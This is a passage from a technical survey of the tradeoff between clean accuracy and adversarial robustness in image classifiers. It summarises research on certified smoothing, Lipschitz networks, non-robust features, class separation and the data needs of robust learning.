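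| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.95 | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.9 | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.8 | 12% at radius 3.0 |

With σ = 0.25, nobody can certify a radius of 1.0 from 100,000 copies, even if every copy gets the same label. A designer who needs that radius has to use more noise, which lowers accuracy on both attacked and unattacked images. A radius of 1.0 is still small for a photograph of this size, since it allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels.

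With enough noise, a smoothed classifier becomes exactly constant on real images. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart in the ℓ2 norm. At a noise level of σ = 1,000, the bound behind the certificate guarantees that a label with 55% of the vote on one image gets at least 52.8% on every other image. That is a majority, so the smoothed classifier gives them all the same label, whichever network it uses.

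As noise increases, accuracy suffers sooner on low-resolution images. Cohen and colleagues show the same photograph at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, each with noise of σ = 0.5. The larger version remains much easier to recognise, because the noise averages out over neighbouring pixels that show the same thing. Designers can therefore use more noise on high-resolution images, and certify larger radii, before the classes become indistinguishable.

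### The loss temperature in 1-Lipschitz networks

A less visible setting has a similar effect in networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) analyse it in *Pay attention to your loss*, mostly for two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network returns a single score f(x), and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The certified radius is the score's distance from zero, |f(x)|.

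These networks have a reputation for low accuracy, and some researchers blamed the Lipschitz constraint. Béthune and colleagues reply that the constraint doesn't limit which answers a network can give. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1 and the same answers. They also gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, and trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit those labels with 99.96% accuracy, which requires a very intricate decision boundary.

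They attribute much of the low accuracy to the training loss, which for one image is

log( 1 + exp( −τ · y · f(x) ) ).

The number τ is the temperature, which most software sets to 1. Its value matters little in an ordinary network, because training can make up for a small τ by making the scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't compensate in this way.

Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. If one image's score is 0.5 on the wrong side of zero and another's is 0.5 on the right side, the misclassified image has 148 times as much influence on training as the correct one at τ = 10, 1.65 times as much at τ = 1, and only 1.05 times as much at τ = 0.1. With a low temperature, widening the certified radius of an image that is already right therefore influences training almost as much as correcting one that is wrong.

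For very small τ, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ · y · f(x)/2, so minimising its average means maximising the average of y · f(x), which Béthune and colleagues call mean certifiable robustness. This is the average certified radius, with the radius counted as negative for wrong answers. If the data contained a single class, the best classifier would be a constant with an infinitely large score.

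A constant answer can also achieve the maximum average when there are two equally common classes. The average is half the difference between the mean score on positive inputs and the mean score on negative ones, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. If the number is large enough, every input gets a positive score, and a classifier that answers "positive" to everything has the same average as the best classifier. Shifting the scores back does not always restore good accuracy. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, every classifier with the maximum average gets nearly half the inputs wrong.

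At less extreme temperatures, the network loses accuracy on unusual inputs first. In one of their examples, each class has a large cluster with 90% of its points and a small cluster with 10%. At a high temperature the network fits all the clusters, but at a low one it treats the small clusters as noise. Similarly, Dobriban and colleagues' best robust classifier never predicts a class that takes up too little room.

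On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with 0.4 million parameters at many settings of τ and of the equivalent parameters in two other losses. Changing these settings moved the networks along a curve from high clean accuracy and low robustness to low clean accuracy and high robustness. With a well-chosen setting, a small network reached 88.2% clean accuracy.

### When the budget reaches images of another class

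In the parity example, the attacker's flip changes the right answer, and a classifier that keeps its old answer is scored as correct even though it is now wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this also happens with handwritten digits. The paper defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an image altered within the budget so that its true class changes but the classifier's label does not, and a constant classifier fails on every such image.

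They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In 2020, it was the only image collection on which networks withstood large changes. Its usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 or 0.4, roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

Their automated attack takes a test digit and searches for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then makes the test digit look as much like that image as the budget permits. They made 100 such images for the ℓ∞ norm, with versions at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, and another 100 by changing a small number of pixels by any amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

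Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. None of the unaltered digits met this standard. Automated attacks succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, while alterations made by hand succeeded on 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. Attacks that changed only a few pixels, an average of 26 out of 784, succeeded on 55% of images.

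The researchers then tested several networks on the images that people now saw as a different digit. The table gives the share of these images on which each network agreed with the people.

| Network | A few pixels changed | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
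| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence that compares the image with a learned model of each digit. In ordinary tests it had a robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, but it kept the outdated label on most of these images. The percentages are based on few images, since only about a fifth of the automated attacks at 0.3 succeeded. Some of the changes also exceed the budgets the defences were designed for. Still, every robust network in the study did worse than the undefended one on all three kinds of attack.

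A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't prevent this failure. One published network was proved to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. On all 100 automatically altered images at that budget, including the unsuccessful ones, its output matched the original label 96% of the time and the people's label 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it matched the people's label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, many of which no longer fit the altered images.

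The test set doesn't reveal the problem because it contains only tidy, centred digits, and few of them resemble the altered images. A network can therefore rely on features that predict the label in the dataset and survive large changes, even though they don't determine what the digit is. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one when every pixel shifts by up to 0.4, although many handwritten marks with that number of bright pixels are not an 8.

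### Choosing a budget that preserves labels

One natural reply is that 0.4 is too large a budget for MNIST, and that a sensible budget never changes the true class. If every permitted change preserves the label, the true labelling function has 100% robust accuracy, and a constant classifier can't beat it. This definition of a sensible budget excludes the parity problem and the converted digits.

Setting such a budget requires knowing, for each image, the distance to the nearest image of another class. People have to judge this distance, and a search can only put an upper limit on it. At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor converted 88% of digits. The automated search converted 37%, which on its own might have suggested that most labels were safe.

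One budget also has to suit every image, so it must be smaller than the shortest change that gives any image a different correct label. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. The same problem arises in any collection with small objects, because a short change is enough to cover one. A budget small enough to rule out replacing the goldfinch also excludes many longer changes that nobody would notice, and a network that passes a test with that budget may still fail on those.

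A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose two images of the same class were always closer together than two images of different classes. Given one labelled example of each class, finding the nearest example would then be enough to label any image correctly.

Gourdeau considers a margin between classes generally realistic for CIFAR-10, where boats look nothing like dogs, and less so for MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. CIFAR-10 does leave more room between the customary budget and changes that obscure an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another, both at least three times that budget.

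Bartoldson and colleagues tested the customary budget of 8/255 by showing people the altered versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The raters judged 727 of these (28%) to be invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that people would label 90.46% of the attacked test set correctly, close to the limit that their scaling laws predict for networks.

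Only three people, all from the research team, did the rating, so these figures are rough. They still affect how to read the leaderboard, because the standard score counts all 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, as failures of the network. If no other change within the budget could have fooled the network and left any of these images recognisable, the network's robust accuracy would rise from 73.7% to 81.0%. Such changes may exist for some or all of the images, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two.

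Training with a small budget doesn't make a network respond properly to larger changes that alter the class. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the converted digits. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Rotating and shifting the digits during training, as well as attacking them, improved agreement, but at large budgets those networks still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

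## Features that predict well but are easily changed

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even when the perturbations are too small to change what an image shows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ perturbation budgets and attacked each trained version with projected gradient descent at the budget used to train it.

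| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing in clean images didn't avoid the loss. When half the images were clean and half were attacked at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

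Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. Ordinary training uses these patterns, and a robust classifier has to do without them.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

They constructed an artificial problem in which this must happen. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong and equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

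With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 away from the correct label. The average of these features then has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The same budget can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change.

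The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. Here δ is a share of errors and not a change to the input. If the budget is at least 2η and p is at least 0.5 but below 1, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%.

The proof depends on what the classifier does when the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. On clean inputs, they disagree 5% of the time, and the weak ones are right. A classifier that is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases.

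Under attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature now correctly contradicts them on 95% of inputs. These conflicts are indistinguishable from those on clean inputs, so the classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all attacked inputs. On the other 5%, all the features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get these right only by predicting the opposite of what all the features indicate, which would cause far more errors on clean inputs than it would prevent under attack.

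A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is the limit for δ = 0.05. Raising its clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points, to 19% or less.

If p is 0.5, the strong feature is no better than chance at predicting the label, and the limit on robust accuracy becomes δ, so clean and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, no classifier can have more than 50% robust accuracy, and a constant classifier is as robust as any other.

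### Why more data does not help

This theorem, like Dobriban and colleagues', holds even for a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution. More training examples only help a learner estimate the weak features better and rely on them more.

Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained on unlimited data. For p up to 0.975 and η of at least 4/√d, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, both accuracies equal p. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract ε, which is at least twice as much. Adversarial training therefore sets all these weights to zero.

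The conflict doesn't require thousands of features. It can arise with two, if one varies much less than the other. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies two equally common classes with normal distributions around opposite means. For independent features and an ℓ2 budget, the best robust classifier gives feature i the weight

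μᵢ / (σᵢ² + τ),

where μᵢ is the size of the feature's mean and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If all the features have the same σ, then τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and changes none of the answers. If they differ, τ takes the most weight from the features that vary least.

For example, suppose feature A has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and feature B has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. B predicts correctly 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for A, but it is much easier to reverse. The table compares the best classifiers at an ℓ2 budget of 0.133, for which τ is 0.1.

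| Classifier | Weight on B relative to A | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 40 | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Best against the attacker | 1.07 | 86.6% | 81.9% |

Kumano studies a simplified transformer, a type of network that can learn a new task from examples included in its input. He proves that adversarial training on many tasks can lower its clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

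Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by the size of the allowed perturbation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

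### Training on images that look mislabelled

Photographs have no list of strong and weak features, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looked for such features indirectly, by changing the training images and testing what a network could still learn from them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image by δ, within a fixed budget, to make y · f(x + δ) as small as possible. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the attack lowers the strong feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84. It lowers a weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak feature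 is useful but non-robust.

Ilyas et al. (2019) tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took a randomly chosen image and altered it until the last internal layer of a robust, adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Any features the robust network ignored still came from the random image, so they didn't predict the label. A new network trained normally on these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When the researchers instead used an undefended network to make the images, a network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

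The relabelling experiment did the reverse and left only non-robust features to learn from:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change that leads an undefended network to classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole collection of such images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

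The new network classified the unaltered test images with good accuracy. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each target class at random, so what people see in an image carried almost no information about its label. In another, they always paired the same classes, so every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would then classify real dogs as cats. The new network must therefore have learned from the small adversarial changes, and the patterns in those changes must also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

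This result may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both.

### Objections to the features explanation

The experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist, but not that they cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything that carries over to ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. These examples exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. Removing non-robust features from a training set would not necessarily remove these blind spots.

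Another objection, from Goh, is that adding a useless, easily changed feature to a useful robust one can produce a combination that the definition counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such combinations can't explain the relabelling result, because a network that had learned only the useless part would fail on the original test images.

The two kinds of feature may also be less distinct than the artificial example suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are artefacts of a dataset from those that are entangled with robust features. An entangled feature responds to a small pattern that looks meaningless by itself but tends to accompany something people recognise, so discarding the feature would lose real information about the object.

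*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness. If non-robust features were as useful as the ordinary features of natural images, a network should be able to learn good internal representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment is weaker evidence of usefulness because it only tests whether the features predict the labels of one dataset.

### Image classes are far apart

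Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness conflict for one artificial distribution. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the two need not conflict on common image datasets. If all pairs of images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each image by at most ε can't move both images in a pair to the same point, so a classifier can label both correctly under any change within that limit.

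Researchers measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. Two of these were SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
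| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of the 73,257 images, which were either duplicates with different labels or extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet contained a few similar cases. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1. Some other MNIST studies use 0.4. Twice that budget is 0.8, and the training set no longer meets the condition.

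They then prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest image in each class and returns the closest class. On the 0–255 scale, every CIFAR-10 training image is at least 54 levels from any training image of another class. If an attacker moves a training image by 8 levels, it is still at most 8 levels from its own class and at least 46 from every other, so the label stays the same.

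This classifier requires every image that each class can contain, including future test images. A designer who has only a training set can instead build a classifier that returns the label of the nearest training image. That classifier can mislabel a new photograph of a dog, because the photograph may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any of the dogs.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images, while their theorem concerns all the images a class can contain. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. They conclude that high accuracy and robustness should both be possible on those test sets.

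However, a gap between the images in a dataset is weak evidence about new images, because two inputs are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one value differs a lot. Suppose someone draws 50,000 inputs from the artificial distribution with 10,000 weak features. The attacker's budget is 0.06, so to pass Yang and colleagues' test, inputs with opposite labels must be 0.12 apart. The closest such pair is practically certain to be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the required distance. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from this distribution.

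Their measurements therefore don't rule out a conflict of this kind in photographs. But they show that overlap between the classes doesn't explain the failures on existing test sets, because no two differently labelled images in those sets are close enough for the attacker to confuse. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to training methods that either let the network's scores change too quickly around the data or don't generalize well to new images.

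### An estimated ceiling on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero if the same input can have different labels. For example, a blurry photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog, and no classifier can be right in both cases.

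One model of robust training spreads each input's label evenly over all points within the perturbation budget. This smoothing can increase the overlap between classes but never reduce it. On an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped clouds, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%.

Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best certified result they cite rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so their limit would leave room to improve by less than five points.

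The argument depends on the classes touching or overlapping. If they are more than 2ε apart, they still don't overlap after smoothing, and the method gives no accuracy limit below 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that people disagreed on the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images in CIFAR-10H, a relabelling project. Some images are ambiguous, but Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error of only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, so most of the 32.51% error in their CIFAR-10 limit must come from the smoothing.

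To calculate that part, they had to estimate how densely each class fills the space of possible images. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small cloud of probability around each known image and adds the clouds together. In 3,072 dimensions, even tens of thousands of images are extremely sparse, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide the clouds are.

The formula behind the 67.49% also isn't a limit on every classifier. It takes the most likely label at each point after smoothing and counts every input within ε of a boundary between these labels as an error. If the correct label alternates between strips 1.5ε wide, every input is within ε of a boundary. The formula then gives a maximum robust accuracy of 0%, even though a constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50%.

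Measured results also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 limit of 67.49%. The limit doesn't depend on how a classifier works or whether it can be certified, so it should apply to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. That network has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the limit's budget of 2/255. For the limit to hold, AutoAttack would need to have missed adversarial examples within 2/255 for at least 6% of the test images. That is possible, but the limit is better read as a rough estimate than as a proven ceiling.

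### When accurate classifiers must change quickly

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a more general condition. Robustness costs accuracy if no near-optimal predictor is smooth, meaning that every predictor with close to the lowest possible clean error changes sharply near many inputs. For classification, he proves that

clean error + robust error ≥ 100% − prediction stability.

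This case holds because robust accuracy is never higher than stability, so robust error alone is at least 100% minus stability. Bahmani's proof also covers other losses and predicting numerical values, and it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

In the artificial example with p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 20% stability, so accuracy and stability must conflict. They don't have to conflict when the classes are far enough apart, because the classifier based on distances is both perfectly accurate and stable. One accurate and stable classifier for CIFAR-10 would show that they don't have to conflict there either, but nobody has trained one. Bahmani also warns against generalising from artificial distributions, since most that researchers have analysed have simple, often linear, near-optimal classifiers.

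### A robust classifier that exists but cannot be learned

Prach and Lampert show in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) how both sides could be partly right. They construct problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from the available data.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. A fixed table assigns each combination a randomly chosen label. The last feature has the same sign as the label but a tiny magnitude, such as 0.01.

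A learner can reach 100% clean accuracy by using only the sign of the last feature. An attacker can erase that feature with a change of 0.01, so a robust classifier has to use the table. Someone who knew the whole table could classify every input correctly, even after any change smaller than 1. But 50,000 examples include at most 1.2% of the table's entries, and the other entries are unrelated to these. Every learning method's robust accuracy, averaged over all possible tables, is therefore below 51%.

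In this problem, inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 features, so the classes are far apart and Yang and colleagues' theorem applies. The robust classifier exists, but a learner needs more data to find it. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, by contrast, the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains however much data there is.

Prach and Lampert then tested which explanation fits real images, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The networks could fit the training images robustly, which suggests that they were not too limited to represent a robust classifier. They could also learn to classify new images accurately without robustness, but robust accuracy on new images was hard to achieve. More training data reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

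They also found directions in the space of images along which the data vary very little. A network given only the part of each image that lies along these directions could still reach high clean accuracy, but a robust classifier can't use differences that small. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' explanation of what ordinary networks learn. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that the larger differences contain enough information to identify the object, and this finding doesn't show otherwise.

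For CIFAR-10, the evidence therefore points more to a problem with how networks learn than to a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the photographs themselves. Tsipras and colleagues allow that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, networks may rely on non-robust features for their present accuracy and lose some of it when robust training removes them. However, Prach and Lampert's tests cover only a small part of the problem, because they used an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, less than a third of the customary 0.5, and mainly networks designed for certification.

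## How data and training objectives set the accuracy cost

In Prach and Lampert's tests, more training data reliably improved robust accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues explain why robust learning can need so much data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In the problem they study, one training example is enough to learn to classify clean inputs well, but learning a robust classifier takes many.

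### Why robust learning can need more examples

The problem has two equally common classes and d features. Feature i is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in both classes, and its mean is μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class. The learner estimates the means by multiplying each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and averaging the results. It uses these estimates as weights and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of its features.

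Suppose there are 10,000 features, each μᵢ is +1 or −1, σ is 6, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The table shows the typical result for a learner with a few training examples.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 69% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99% |

With one example, each weight is the true mean plus an error of typical size 6. These errors do little harm on a clean input, because they are unrelated to that input's noise and mostly cancel in a sum of 10,000 terms. An attacker can make them add up by moving every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This drop is 1.21 per feature, more than the average score of 1 per feature. A learner who knew the true means would lose only 0.25 per feature and would have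 practically 100% robust accuracy.

Averaging n examples shrinks the errors to σ/√n. When the errors are still much larger than the means, the attacker can lower the score by about 0.8 · ε · σ/√n per feature, so the average score stays positive only if n is above roughly 0.64 · ε² · σ². One example is enough for clean accuracy if σ² grows no faster than √d. When σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. With 100 million features and σ = 60, one example gives 99.7% clean accuracy, but the learner needs about 150 for robust accuracy above 50%.

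Schmidt and colleagues prove that other learning methods can't do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, or practically 50%. As they point out, a classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well.

The attacker in the proof needs only one fixed change for each class. Suppose the class means are drawn from a standard normal distribution. With few examples, the learner's best estimates of the means must stay close to zero, because the noise is much larger than the signal. If every estimate is smaller than the attacker's budget ε, the attacker can subtract the estimated class mean from each input, and the learner can no longer tell the two classes apart. With 100 million features, σ = 60 and six examples, the largest estimate is about 0.24, which is within a budget of 0.25.

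The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse features that are always +1 or −1, each matching the example's class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network gave it nearly the best published robustness at a budget of 0.1.

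Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

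### Enough data, but too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that lack of data is the main obstacle. They prove that if a robust classifier exists for each distribution the data might have, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. The problem that Schmidt and colleagues study has essentially 2^d candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. In Prach and Lampert's problem with a random table, the logarithm is in the millions, so 50,000 examples fall far short.

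The method behind this theorem tests every candidate classifier on the training data, which could take impractically long. Bubeck and colleagues therefore construct a problem in which a simple linear rule classifies clean inputs well and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. Finding that classifier is intractable for a large family of algorithms that use the data only through averages, as gradient descent does, because they would need exponentially many averages. No one knows whether photographs are hard in this way. If they are, more images could still help by allowing an easier learning method to work.

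### Correct labels can raise clean error

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, and more correctly labelled data would normally improve a classifier.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how adding altered examples to the training data can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They use linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and assume that the true weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) make no errors on clean or altered inputs. The learner has more weights than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and it picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

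Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. The learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1), so it misses the first feature and gets the second one right only because its default weight is zero.

We now add the example (1, 1, 0), which stands in for an altered input, again with its correct value 1. The first two weights must then add up to 1, and setting each to ½ gives the smallest sum of squares. This reduces the error on the first weight from 1 to ½ but raises the error on the second from 0 to ½.

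The effect on clean error depends on how large the features usually are. If v₁ and v₂ are the average squares of the first two features, clean error was v₁ before the addition and is (v₁ + v₂)/4 after it. For v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75. In general, for w₁ + w₂ above zero, the extra example raises clean error exactly when

v₂ · (w₁ − 3w₂) > v₁ · (3w₁ − w₂).

The harm comes from the learner's bias toward small weights, which treats all directions alike, although errors in some directions raise clean error much more than errors in others. Extra correct examples can't raise clean error if the features are uncorrelated and have the same average square, or if the examples cover every direction. Adding (1, 0, 0) with its correct value would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero.

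A second example in the paper is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a smooth curve. With a few points on different steps, the curve is nearly straight and follows the staircase well. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height forces the curve to be flat around every point. It then bends sharply between them and has large errors where there is little data.

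Most earlier explanations, including Tsipras and colleagues' account based on weak features, imply that accuracy and robustness would conflict even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because people recognise slightly altered photographs. They also trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data and found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the amount of data grew. They suggest that the gap might disappear with infinite data, but the trend isn't enough to establish that it would, because a gap that levelled off at two or three percentage points would look much the same over the sizes they could test.

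### Unlabelled and generated images

Labels are the expensive part of a dataset, and robust training can use images that have none. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes the procedure, called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a larger collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both collections.

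It works because an ordinary classifier is already accurate on clean images, so most of the guessed labels are right. In the problem with 10,000 features, one labelled example is enough to classify 99.7% of new inputs correctly. Averaging those inputs with their guessed labels estimates the means almost as well as averaging inputs with true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that, in the Gaussian problem, learning from unlabelled examples requires the same number of examples as learning from labelled ones, up to a constant factor. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that this method can reach high robust accuracy even when the labelled examples alone can't produce any useful robustness.

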